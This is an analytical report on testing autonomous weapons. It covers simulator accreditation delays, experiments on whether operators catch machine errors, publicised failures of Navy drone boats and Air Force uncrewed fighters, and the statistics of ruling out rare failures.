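By then, the simulated F-35 was also out of date. It appears to have represented a software series that pilots had flown in operational tests in 2018 and 2019, whereas testers had finished evaluating a much later series in June 2022. The long effort to accredit the old configuration delayed preparations for testing the next one. As of the end of fiscal 2025, DOT&E expected accreditation of a simulator with the newer 30R08 software in early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. That would be about five years after the software first flew in December 2021. A second site, in Nevada, was due to follow by September 2027. DOT&E also found it "unacceptable"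 that the program had ordered only one more update of the simulated aircraft beyond the release due in 2026.

If a developer retrains an autonomous weapon every few weeks, five years is too long to wait for an accredited simulation of each version. Engineers could shorten the delay by running the weapon's real software in the simulator and replacing it whenever the developer issues an update. They would still have to repeat enough of the validation to check whether the new software reacts to simulated sensor data as it does to real data.

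## Experiments on whether operators catch the machine's mistakes

A simulation can estimate how often a weapon picks the wrong target, but not how often its operator would notice the mistake and stop the weapon. To study how operators respond, researchers have people work with simulated weapons or, in simpler experiments, show them pictures along with a machine's advice.

Operators can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, as when the Patriot missile crews of 2003 defaulted to automated settings. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although, according to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified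 it as civilian.

Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or to do nothing because no alarm sounded (an error of omission). Errors of omission matter most for a supervised autonomous weapon, which attacks unless somebody stops it.

### Planting known errors

To measure automation bias and aversion, researchers decide in advance which of the machine's outputs will be wrong. Suppose an operator sees 100 labelled pictures, and 20 of the labels are wrong. If the operator accepts 5 of the 20 wrong labels, the rate of automation bias is 25 per cent, and if the operator also rejects 8 of the 80 correct ones, the rate of aversion is 10 per cent.

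Testers need to measure both how often operators stop wrong attacks and how often they block correct ones. Suppose an operator stops 75 per cent of wrong attacks and blocks 10 per cent of correct ones. If the weapon chooses wrongly once in 1,000 attacks, the operator will block about 100 correct attacks in every 1,000, or about 133 for each wrong attack stopped. A commander would probably tell the operator to interfere less, and the operator might then miss more of the wrong attacks.

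### Friend or foe in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment of this kind with a military task. Horowitz also led the revision of Directive 3000.09. The experiment included about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify it.

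In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

The main result is that people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. They did so 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and more knowledge corrects this.

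The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice. Only 25 participants answered both AI quiz questions correctly, so the estimate for the most knowledgeable people depends heavily on the shape of the curve the researchers fitted.

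### Cadets and soldiers

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Using a statistical model, they estimated that cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following the AI's advice when it was wrong, and the comparison group an 18.2 per cent chance. These figures cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

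Cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The model adjusts for this but not for the three years between the surveys, when chatbots made AI mistakes familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues doubt that this changed much for the average person. They suggest that military training may explain the cadets' advantage but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

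They also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate, about 45 per cent. That rate is probably a poor measure of distrust. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds included AI advice, which gives roughly 519 easier rounds with advice. The published rate is based on 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI's answer matched the cadet's own. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice.

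Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still in testing. The advice was no more likely to be right in the first case. If crews respond the same way, telling them a weapon has passed its tests will make them more willing to accept its mistakes.

An Australian team used a task closer to firing a weapon. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 81 trainee officers acted as gunners protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled gun. They watched 20-second clips of a stranger approaching and decided whether to shoot. The screen showed a correct label, a wrong label or no label.

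The labels had no statistically significant effect. In clear footage, the 54 trainees in the first round decided correctly 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with none and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones. Each condition had about 216 decisions, so the 2.7-point gap between correct and wrong labels has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from correct labels. The other 27 trainees saw blurred footage and did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, probably by chance.

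The trainees' eyesight caused more errors than the labels did. One set of clips showed a person holding either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. For a figure in military clothing with a wrong label, the researchers' model gives a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision when the object was a rifle, but only 32 per cent when it was the camera. The correct decision with the camera was to hold fire, so by this estimate the trainees would have shot the person about two times in three. The researchers infer elsewhere that trainees hesitated to shoot, which is hard to reconcile with this result. A gunner who ignores the labels avoids automation bias but also gets no help from correct labels.

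In the largest study of military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica they had built of a real AI system that recommends targets. The abstract, reprinted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when an attack would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, though Shereshevsky does not say how large it was.

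This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But officers who approve fewer strikes may not be catching the wrong ones, since an officer who distrusts every recommendation equally will reject good and bad alike. More detail may not help officers tell them apart. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely.

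### What DoD tells testers to measure

Under Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, both within its operating envelope and when it leaves that envelope. They must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission. Other required measures are ease of use, the quality of instructions, and the confidence between the user and the system. The manual also calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments" of operators, which could include tracking their eyes or heart rate.

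The manual leaves the methods to the testers and sets no pass marks. Testers could measure prediction by pausing a simulation at random moments and asking the operator what the weapon will do next. They could measure reactions by planting a fault and timing the response. The manual also lists "workload" but defines it as how much work the system can handle, whereas specialists in human performance usually mean the burden on the operator. A test team that followed the manual's definition could record how many targets the weapon tracked and miss that its operator had stopped keeping up.

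In its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, the Department of Defense concedes that its models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems "are not yet comprehensive or mature".

### Twenty seconds to stop a missile

Even an operator with perfect judgement needs time to use it. Suppose an autonomous launcher fires at a civilian truck 6 kilometres away with a missile that flies at 300 metres a second. The operator has 20 seconds before impact. Testers subtract the time the operator needs to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, and act. Suppose understanding takes 7 seconds, the shorter of the two limits in the aircraft test.

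| | Watching one missile | Watching four |
|---|---|---|
| Time before impact | 20 s | 20 s |
| Noticing the problem | 6 s | 11 s |
| Identifying the truck | 7 s | 7 s |
| Sending the order and turning the missile away | 4 s | 4 s |
| Time left | 3 s | −2 s |

The operator watching four missiles makes the right decision, but the truck is still hit. The weapon is unchanged, so a test with one missile per operator would have missed the problem.

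The average time an operator takes to notice a mistake can also mislead. Identification and action take 11 seconds, which leaves 9 for noticing. If an operator needs longer than that in 30 per cent of cases, at least 30 per cent of mistaken attacks will succeed, even if the average is 6 seconds. Testers therefore need the full range of reaction times, preferably from tired operators with other work to do. A virtual simulator can provide this, but the aircraft test cannot, because its survey removed the noticing stage by telling participants when to look and what to decide. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission.

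### From the laboratory to combat

The machines in these experiments are wrong far more often than any weapon that a military would field. The Australian clips included as many wrong labels as correct ones, and many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake they noticed. A crew whose weapon has been right 500 times in a row has had no such reason to distrust it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Experiments in which the machine often errs therefore probably underestimate how often a crew would miss a rare mistake.

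Low stakes may make experiments overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares civilian experiments and finds that many of those that detected the bias used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker bias or none. On this evidence, a trained crew might check more carefully than a survey participant, though perhaps not after 20 hours awake. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20, so neither tested the effect of fatigue.

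Operators' decisions also depend on their orders. A passage from the Israeli study, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, mentions reports that operators in Gaza approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an experiment on individual judgement would miss the main cause, because an operator following a rule to accept anything above a set score isn't showing a bias.

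Experiments in which people are asked only to accept or reject a recommendation do not test what happens when the software has already removed better options from the screen. In ordinary automation bias, as War on the Rocks describes it, a commander can see several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the machine's choice. Here, the commander cannot weigh the better options because the screen does not show them.

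Despite these problems, no other method lets researchers set how often a machine is wrong and count how many of its errors people catch. Accident investigators can study only the errors that happened, and few range officers would deliberately let a live weapon attack the wrong target. But the aircraft test and the Australian study made little use of this advantage, because the machine's advice was wrong about half the time in both. Lamparth and colleagues varied the system's accuracy in their crisis game, but only as a figure in the briefing, so players never saw the system succeed or fail.

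A better experiment would give some operators a machine that errs once in 2 decisions, and others one that errs once in 20 or once in 200. The last group would be the hardest to study, but it is still feasible. Researchers need about 96 planted errors to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share that operators miss. At one error in 200, that requires about 19,200 decisions. If each decision takes 20 seconds, the total is about 107 hours, or a little over two hours for each of 50 operators. Each operator would meet only about two errors. The first would be more informative, because many operators who noticed it would probably start checking more carefully.

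## Live trials and field exercises

Live trials can expose a weapon to things that nobody thought to put into a simulator, such as a snowfall or a tow rope, so they are the best check on the other methods. But they are so expensive that testers run few of them, and the organisers control most of what happens.

### Tests and exercises

New US weapons usually go through the manufacturer's tests, then developmental tests and finally operational tests. Many also appear in large exercises, which armed forces hold mainly for reasons other than testing weapons.

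| | Developmental test | Operational test | Large exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Find faults and check specifications | Judge whether ordinary units can do the mission with the weapon | Train forces or try out new ideas |
| Operators | Mostly engineers and test pilots | Typical users | Whichever units take part, often with company staff helping |
| Control | Tight, so that testers can change one condition at a time | Looser, with an opposing force that can act within limits | Little, because the schedule has to suit everyone else taking part |
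| Recording | Detailed, including the weapon's internal data | Detailed on results, often less so on internal data | Patchy, unless testers fit recorders beforehand |

To explain a mistaken attack, engineers need to know what was there as well as what the weapon sensed. On a test range, radars, cameras and vehicle-mounted satellite trackers record what was there. If a drone mistakes a truck for a missile launcher in an exercise with hundreds of vehicles, nobody may be able to work out afterwards which truck it was.

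DOT&E still wants more data from exercises. The office's acting head wrote in the introduction to its fiscal 2024 report that the conditions in operational tests "routinely reveal new vulnerabilities and failure modes". He added that dedicated operational tests alone are not enough to handle the complexity of AI software, and that the testing workforce cannot keep growing to match. Exercises offer many more hours of use in more varied conditions. But program offices have to plan early for the recorders, and testers cannot have a brigade repeat its attack with one condition, such as fog, removed.

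### When the organisers need a success

A demonstration is a live event that organisers stage to show commanders, buyers or legislators that a weapon works. They rehearse it, pick a target the weapon handles well, wait for good weather, and postpone if something looks wrong that morning. These precautions are sensible for a demonstration, but they leave few ways for the weapon to fail.

Suppose officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that a drone is reliable enough to field. In a demonstration, a reliable drone would succeed 99 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 90 per cent. A success should raise their estimate only to about 52 per cent (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90)). In a harder trial, which reliable drones pass 80 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 20 per cent, a success would raise it to 80 per cent.

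A failed demonstration is much stronger evidence, because a reliable drone would hardly ever fail under such easy conditions. With the same figures, the officials should lower their estimate to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9 per cent.

Successful demonstrations are still useful early in a program, when no one yet knows whether the parts can work together at all, because one success shows that they can.

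### Recognition software outside the laboratory

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition tool that was right about 25 per cent of the time, although the tool's own estimate was about 90 per cent. He said the tool had been trained on images of a single missile seen at a slant and then had to find several missiles from almost directly overhead.

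This figure is old and was one official's spoken estimate, so it is weak evidence about current tools. The cause is more instructive: the new images were unlike the tool's training data, but its confidence stayed high, so anyone who relied on that confidence would have missed the problem.

The best-known figures from Army exercises concern Maven, a DoD project that uses AI to find objects in surveillance images. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the opening of a Bloomberg report about a 2020 exercise. The software scanned satellite images and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps in North Carolina confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Bloomberg also reported that Maven identified tanks correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for soldiers,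 and that Maven's rate fell to 30 per cent in snow.

Those rates are from February 2024 or earlier. The software has changed since, and newer public figures are hard to find. The rates also leave out false alarms, which matter more for unintended engagements. Suppose the software examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are tanks, and wrongly labels 2 per cent of the others as tanks. In clear weather it would find 30 tanks and mislabel 19 other vehicles, so 39 per cent of the vehicles it marked would not be tanks. In snow it would find only 15 tanks, so even if false alarms did not increase, 56 per cent of the marked vehicles would not be tanks.

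The corps used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to develop the Maven Smart System, the software through which soldiers use Maven's results, as Probasco describes in *Building the Tech Coalition*, so the software could change from one exercise to the next. For the fourth, in October 2021, the Army planned to have F-35s drop two live bombs on range targets selected by AI, according to Defense One's *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?* (2021). The main aim was to find out whether AI could speed up finding and hitting targets. Two bombs might show where the process is slow, but they are too few to establish how often the AI picks the wrong target.

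The target was sometimes a stand-in. C4ISRNET reported that in the first Scarlet Dragon experiment, in late 2020, the software found an inflatable tank in the open and passed the data to a Marine missile system. (Bloomberg described a decommissioned tank and an Army launcher, which may belong to a different event, or one of the accounts may be wrong.) Inflatable tanks are cheap and expendable, but armies also use them as decoys. The exercise therefore counted as a success a detection that, in combat, could have led the missile system to fire at a decoy, as an enemy would have intended.

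During a Scarlet Dragon exercise at Fort Bragg in December 2025, an experimental "mothership" drone released smaller drones in flight, according to the U.S. Department of War. The department calls Scarlet Dragon the corps' "premier innovation exercise".

### The Navy's drone boats in 2025

Three trials off the US coast in 2025 had failures that became public. Some of the boats involved belonged to Replicator, a $1 billion program that DoD launched in 2023 to acquire thousands of drones quickly. None of the failures involved an attack on a target, so they are evidence about control and navigation.

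In May, more than a dozen boats running Anduril's autonomy software, Lattice, shut down during a Navy exercise. They idled automatically because they were not following their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Crews towed them in overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. In a routine follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if the software configuration was not corrected. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reprints this part of the Journal's article.

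Directive 3000.09 calls for a weapon that cannot keep to its limits to stop or consult its operator, so the boats' automatic shutdown may have worked as intended. It still left a dozen vessels adrift at night, and in wartime the enemy might have reached them first.

In June a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a harbour in California when the drone suddenly accelerated. Katrina Manson describes the three-minute incident in the book *Project Maven*, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). The drone's autonomous mode, which should have stayed off until it was well out to sea, had switched on. Its software, made by L3Harris, required it to stay 80 metres away from every other object, which it could not do on a shorter towline. The drone swerved from side to side, capsized the support boat and threw the captain into the water,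 then turned and sped towards the capsized boat for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered a boat into its path while a third crew pulled the first captain out.

Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomous mode. L3Harris replied that the operator was not its employee. The operator's employer matters for blame, but the design was weak because one mistaken message from anyone could start a boat under tow. The repairs addressed this weakness by adding a physical button to each boat to block such commands and a prominent display of the boat's current mode.

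The boat's rule about keeping its distance was reasonable at sea but caused trouble when the boat was attached to a tow rope. A simulation that included towing could have exposed the conflict, but designers who expect the software to be off in harbour have little reason to include it.

In July, during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats, one vessel stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit its side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision between the boats, which were made by Saronic and BlackSea. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that this collision and the June incident resulted from a mix of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment.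 DoD indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million but did not answer questions about the cause, so the pause does not prove that L3Harris's software was at fault. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

That April, the Navy office in charge had called a successful demonstration of the software controlling BlackSea's boats "a major step forward". The demonstration may well have gone as described, but it did not include a second company's boat or a tow.

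The Navy was also testing these boats while the test methods were still new. DOT&E reported that in fiscal 2024 it was working with the developers of autonomous vessels to identify what test facilities they needed and to develop test methods. According to Manson, Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel.

### The uncrewed fighters of 2026

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two designs into production, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, and it wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. The Air Force insists that a person will make every decision to fire. If the operator also selects each target, DoD counts the aircraft as semi-autonomous and doesn't require a senior review.

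By July, the YFQ-44A had fired its first missile, an AIM-120, over the Mojave Desert. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes how testers worked up to the shot in steps. They first flew the aircraft with an inert missile to check its handling. They then checked the data link between aircraft and missile, using a simulated environment to confirm that the aircraft carried out its operator's commands precisely. Developmental tests should proceed this way because, if the final shot fails, the earlier steps have already ruled out several causes.

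According to Anduril's account, quoted in Trevithick's *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (2026), the aircraft took off, Anduril's software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to attack, and it fired. The target existed only as data. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, stressed that the missile "was tracking the target" but declined to give details (Breaking Defense, *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, 2026). With nothing in the sky for its radar to detect, the missile was presumably following position data sent to it. An Air Force spokesperson said the missile was inert (Air Force Times, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026), which must mean that it had a working motor but no explosive warhead, since it flew.

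The YFQ-42A followed in November with a shot from its internal weapons bay, the first by an aircraft of this type, according to Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*. Its target was digital too, as Stassis (2026) reported in Defense News. Turkey and Australia had both fired missiles at physical target drones from similar aircraft in December 2025. The two kinds of shot test different parts of an attack:

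| Part of the attack | Simulated target | Target drone |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carries and releases the missile safely | Tested | Tested |
| Operator's order reaches the aircraft | Tested | Tested |
| Sensors find the target | Not tested | Tested, unless the target reports its own position |
| Missile's radar locks on | Not tested | Tested |
| Missile gets close enough to destroy the target | Calculated | Tested |
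| Missile copes with jamming and decoys | Not tested | Tested only if the target uses them |
| Crew or software tells an enemy from an airliner | Not tested | Not tested, unless other aircraft are nearby |

A simulated target is a good choice for a first shot because it cannot collide with the new aircraft and engineers can place it wherever they need it. A missile that leaves a weapons bay badly can destroy the aircraft that fired it, and a real release is more convincing evidence of safe separation than any calculation. But the test skipped most of the steps in which a weapon could attack the wrong aircraft. The Air Force's General Dale White said the test provided "operational validation" that the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits set by a pilot. The same announcement more accurately calls the work developmental testing.

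### A crash and its cause

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The Air Force and the manufacturer reviewed the accident together and traced it to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). Engineers changed the software, and flights resumed on 21 May.

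David Alexander, president of General Atomics' aircraft business, later explained in an interview with Trimble (2026), *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the company had designed a new autopilot for a fighter's sharp turns. The new autopilot had made about 43 flights, while the standard one, for slower drones, had flown nearly 700,000 sorties. That long record was little help because the standard autopilot never had to make such turns. A target recogniser's record on a slow surveillance drone is also likely to be of little help when the recogniser moves to a fighter.

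The crash is not evidence about how the aircraft would choose targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot handles the basics of flight, while separate mission software, the "AI pilot", decides on manoeuvres from a person's broad directions. But an ordinary fault in one layer stopped flight tests of everything on the aircraft for six weeks. A program with a fixed deadline would have to make up that time, and might do so by cutting the last trials, which are usually the most realistic.

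Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the program, said in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the response to the crash supported the Air Force's decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". Losing an uncrewed prototype over a desert is better than losing a production aircraft beside a crewed fighter. The argument is less convincing as a defence of the schedule, because the Air Force ordered the YFQ-42A into production about five months before it announced the aircraft's first missile shot. Any fault that later shots expose may also be present in aircraft already on the assembly line.

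### Emerald Flag

In November 2026 the drones flew in formation for the first time and practised long-range air combat tactics under Shield AI's Hivemind software, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026).

At the start of December, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, report that a test wing runs the exercise and usually focuses it on networks and command. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, of the unit preparing the drones for service, said in September that the drones would join crewed fighters in a live offensive mission for the first time. Bartlett wanted to learn whether pilots come to trust the drones and whether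 the radio and target-marking button work properly. The Air Force had published no results by 3 December.

Emerald Flag is well suited to these questions. A pilot who is watching a radar, talking to three other aircraft and running low on fuel may send an order to the wrong drone, and a test with one pilot and one drone would probably not reveal this mistake. Because the exercise has only four drones, it can show that the mistake happens but can give only a rough idea of how often.

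Earlier in the year, airmen from the same unit flew several sorties with a YFQ-44A without relying on engineers or test pilots. They were typical users, as in an operational test, but they were working out how to deploy and maintain the aircraft. Readers told that "ordinary airmen have flown it" could easily think it had passed an operational test.

### What test ranges leave out

Range staff must clear people from the area and stop any weapon that heads out of it. Stopping the weapon also ends the observation. If a safety officer destroys a drone that turns towards a public road, the testers never learn whether it would have attacked a car there. The reported success rate then depends on how the testers count such trials. If 3 of 50 flights end this way and the other 47 succeed, testers who discard the 3 as "no test" will report a success rate of 100 per cent, while those who count them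 as failures will report 94 per cent.

Most ranges also contain few things that a weapon should leave alone. If testers put ten old tanks in an empty desert and a drone hits all ten, they learn that it can find tanks, but not how often it would attack the wrong thing, because the range held nothing else to attack. A drone that attacked every vehicle it saw would get the same score. Testers can add parked buses, farm machinery and heated dummies, and on a range for autonomous weapons these should probably outnumber the targets. An empty bus with a cold engine still looks different to an infrared camera from one full of passengers.

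Old tanks and target drones are also poor copies of current enemy equipment. A decommissioned tank may have no running engine, no crew and no fresh camouflage. It may be easier or harder for the recogniser to identify than a real target, and the testers won't know which unless they have good images of the real equipment.

Secrecy limits how well testers can imitate an enemy's countermeasures. A realistic jammer's signal reveals what American intelligence knows about the original, and foreign satellites or ships may record both the signal and the weapon's response. Strong jamming can also disrupt civilian navigation. Testers can move this work into a shielded chamber or a simulation, but they then lose the field conditions. Operators in Ukraine face actual enemy jamming, and Ukrainian personnel told Reuters that Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation.

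A small number of trials, such as two missile shots or 43 flights, can rule out only a fairly high failure rate, even if each trial is very realistic. Engineers may also change the software between flights, as they did with the X-62A, so the flight total covers several versions of the weapon.

### What reaches the public

Armed forces and companies announce successes when it suits them. The Air Force published photographs of its missile shots but withheld the details for operational security. This is defensible, since the range of a shot or the behaviour of a data link would interest an enemy. But it leaves readers to rely mostly on the terms "live fire" and "strike", from which they can't tell that the target was imaginary.

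Failures tend to become public through leaks or through accidents too visible to hide. In November 2025, reporters revealed that two of Anduril's Altius drones had crashed in Air Force tests. One fell from 2.4 kilometres over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, and the other spiralled into the ground. A Ghost X helicopter drone also crashed during Army training in Germany in January 2025. Anduril wrote in a blog post, "We do fail … a lot". A spokesperson called the incidents Reuters had documented "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but did not say how those flights had gone.

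Anduril reasonably argues that a developer who never fails in testing is probably not testing hard enough. But outsiders need to know the number of failures, the number of flights and the conditions to judge the Altius drone. Reuters could not find out how many Altius flights had failed. The conditions matter because 2,000 uneventful hours in calm weather would not offset two crashes in the kind of flight the drone would make in war.

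Two hypothetical drones each fail in 20 of 100 trials. The maker of the first publicises 40 of its 80 successes, and reporters discover 2 of its failures. The public record therefore shows 2 failures in 42 trials, which suggests a failure rate of about 5 per cent. The second drone belongs to a secret program that announces nothing, and reporters again discover 2 failures, so the public record suggests a failure rate of 100 per cent.

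Leaks are biased too. A recogniser that mislabels one truck in 30 may matter far more than a boat jumping over another boat, but it doesn't make as good a video. Sources may also have a stake in a pending decision. When a dozen people described the Navy's troubles to Reuters, DoD was reviewing whether to restructure or close the office that bought the boats, and some of those sources may have hoped for a particular result. The videos are still genuine, but these biases may explain why these failures became public and others did not.

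The repository of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate committee's draft would give investigators a more complete list than leaks do. To calculate a failure rate, they would also need a record of the trials in which nothing went wrong.

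## How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

Thirty successful firings in a row are weaker evidence of a weapon's reliability than they may seem. A weapon that fails on average once in every 20 firings would produce the same record about one time in five.

### The limit after a clean record

If a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want the highest failure rate that could still plausibly produce a clean record. By convention, they rule out any rate that would do so less than 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper limit:

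p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Once n reaches a few dozen, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Two missile shots can therefore rule out only very high failure rates. Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many trials. At one firing a day, 2,995 firings would take more than eight years.

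A reliable weapon can also fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the 1 per cent limit the test is meant to support, it still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Testers could allow for this by accepting one failure, but they would then need 473 trials to support the same limit.

Only trials in which the failure could have happened count towards n. If the test range has no buses, for example, n is zero for attacks on buses.

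Testers also have to record which kind of failure occurred. Four "failures" in a log might be four missed targets or four attacks on the wrong vehicle. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a similar problem in software that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. It finds that logs without the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

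### Trials that share conditions

The formula assumes that each trial is an independent chance to fail. Range schedules make this unlikely. If a crew fires 30 missiles over three days, ten a day, each day's firings share the same weather, crew and calibration. In the extreme case, where the day alone determines whether the weapon works, the 30 firings count as only three trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 63 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent.

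In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) analysed how confidence changes when an assessor is unsure whether tests are independent. In one example, the assessor begins 75 per cent confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails no more than once in 10,000. Successful tests raise the assessor's confidence at first, but if the assessor suspects even slightly that successes tend to come in runs, further successes eventually lower it.

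A system that fails once in 100,000 uses should fail about ten times in a million tests. If no failures appear, the assessor has to take other explanations more seriously, such as tests that were too easy or a checking program that missed the failures. In some cases, a few failures would leave the assessor more confident than none. A million live missile firings are impractical, but engineers often run that many simulations. If a million simulated attacks produce no errors, they should check whether the simulator can register an error at all.

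### Why an enemy breaks random sampling

According to Salako and Zhao, statistical testing requires each situation to be as common in the trials as in actual use. Testers can consult weather records to try to match how often fog or rain occurs, but they can't match the frequency of an enemy's actions.

Suppose a drone fails only when a truck has a certain pattern of reflective tape on its roof, and one truck in 1,000 has it. In 299 trials with randomly chosen trucks, testers would miss the weakness 74 per cent of the time. Even if they found it, they would correctly report a failure rate of 0.1 per cent for ordinary traffic. An enemy who discovers the weakness will put the tape on every truck, and the failure rate will approach 100 per cent.

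Testers can instead set a separate upper limit on the failure rate for each attack they know about. After 59 trials without a failure against one type of decoy, they can be 95 per cent confident that it defeats the drone less than 5 per cent of the time. Ten types would take 590 trials. These limits are more useful than one average over all conditions, but they don't cover a type of decoy that nobody has tried.

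### Updates and the trial count

Suppose testers run 30 trials on each of ten software versions and see no failures. Only 30 of the 300 successes involve the version that troops will use, so the upper limit on that version's failure rate is 9.5 per cent, not 1 per cent. Testers can add the earlier trials only if they have reason to think that no update made the weapon worse. Salako and Muhammad cite methods that carry evidence across a change under assumptions of this kind. The assumption needs its own support, because DOT&E found that functions that had worked in earlier F-35 software failed in a later version.

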